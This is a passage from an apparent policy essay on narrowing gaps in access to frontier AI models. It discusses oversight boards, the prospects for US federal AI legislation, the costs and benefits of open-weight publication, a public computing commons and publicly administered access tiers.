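The second recommendation would concentrate access in fewer hands, and the oversight bodies are supposed to balance this. They will be weak if the executives who control the model appoint all their members, so at least some members should be people the chief executive can't dismiss.

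Stix and colleagues also suggest that governments could offer developers access to energy and better security in return for openness about their internal models. The trade might be worthwhile because secrecy about the strongest models is dangerous. But more energy would let a developer run more chips, so the government would be helping to increase the developer's lead while the public learned more about it.

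### The prospects for a federal law

A new US law is unlikely to pass. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects the Democrats to hold at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. A standalone AI bill would normally need 60 Senate votes, which he thinks is possible. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reports, have a better chance, perhaps as part of bills that Congress has to pass anyway.

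Anthropic's position has also been inconsistent. Tech Trenches reports that in October Anthropic was promoting a draft bill that would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Under that draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An Anthropic policy official soon said the company would revise the part about state laws. Amodei's essay says states should be free to go further than federal law. It does not name a bill or sponsor for the speed limit.

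Tech Trenches also complains that evaluators, government tests and waiting periods would burden smaller developers more than Anthropic, which has just sold shares in an $81 billion offering. This is a fair point about fixed costs such as testing. But Amodei would apply the waiting period only to models at the frontier with significantly greater capabilities, so a small developer that was catching up might not have to wait.

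### Publishing the models

An open-weight release narrows the gap for users more than any other proposal. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, it can't withdraw the model, reserve an unrestricted version for friends or raise the price. Criminals get the same access, and users can easily remove the safeguards from a model they run on their own computers.

In Commey's illustrative figures, withholding a model keeps a substitute from sophisticated attackers for 1.05 years on average and from ordinary defenders for 1.43. Publishing it would give each group that much extra time with it, which allows a rough comparison of the benefits and harms. Let B be the benefit of a year's access for defenders and H the harm from a year's access for attackers. Publishing does more good than harm if

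1.43·B > 1.05·H

That means the yearly harm can be up to 1.36 times the yearly benefit. This ratio depends on delays that nobody has measured. For a model that could help cause a pandemic, the harm could be so large that no plausible benefit would justify publication.

Trusted access is a third option besides publishing and withholding. Suppose a trusted-access programme immediately gives defenders half the benefit they would get from publication and admits no attackers. Publishing would then add only the other half, so it would be worthwhile only if the harm were no more than 0.68 times B. As trusted access reaches more defenders, the case for publishing a dangerous model gets weaker. That case is strongest for models with many harmless uses and for people whom no programme is likely to admit.

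A developer could also wait to publish a model until similar ones were already available. This would add little danger and would not reduce the developer's lead, but it would give people a fallback if a company or government cut off their access to a newer model. Setting a fixed date for publication, like the expiry of a patent, would make that protection more dependable. The rule would need an exception for models whose dangers had not become easier to manage by then.

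### Public computing power and publicly run tiers

Publishing a model does little for people who can't afford to run it. A public research commons would give universities and non-profit groups shared models, data and computing power, and make their results available to everyone. It would mainly narrow the gaps in volume and information.

The cost would be large but not impossible to meet. In late August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used about $600 of AI a day. Giving 10,000 public researchers the same budget for 250 working days would cost $1.5 billion a year, less than 2% of Anthropic's share offering. Google made a similar private offer of free use to 10,000 scientists, but it lasted only six months and Google set the terms.

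A commons can't supply a frontier model that its developer refuses to share. It could start with open-weight models and buy access to closed ones, but its researchers would still be some months behind. For much medical or environmental research, that delay may matter less than having enough computing power to use the model properly. The commons would also need a fair way to choose projects, or well-connected universities would take most of the supply.

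For models too dangerous to give to everyone, a public body could decide, instead of developers, who qualifies. It could publish the evidence required for each tier of access, explain refusals, and let an independent panel hear appeals. A small security firm would then have the same right to apply as one of the developer's investors. Developers would still build the safeguards, but they could no longer exclude a qualified customer for commercial reasons.

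In June 2026, US officials chose who could use Mythos 5 and left out every foreign institution, which shows a risk of this idea. Fist and colleagues warn against creating a regulator that is easy to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. A public body would improve on the present arrangement only if the law protected it from both ministers and developers, and if courts could overturn its decisions. Foreign applicants would need rights too, or every country without a frontier developer would still depend on the US government.

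Publicly run tiers would also have to cover developers' own staff to shorten the longest delays in access. The public body running them could set conditions for a whole company, since licensing each internal use would be slow and intrusive. For example, it could limit how long a company may use a model for research before qualified outsiders can apply for access. The company could still keep a model from the general public when it had good reason to, but it could not remain the only user indefinitely.
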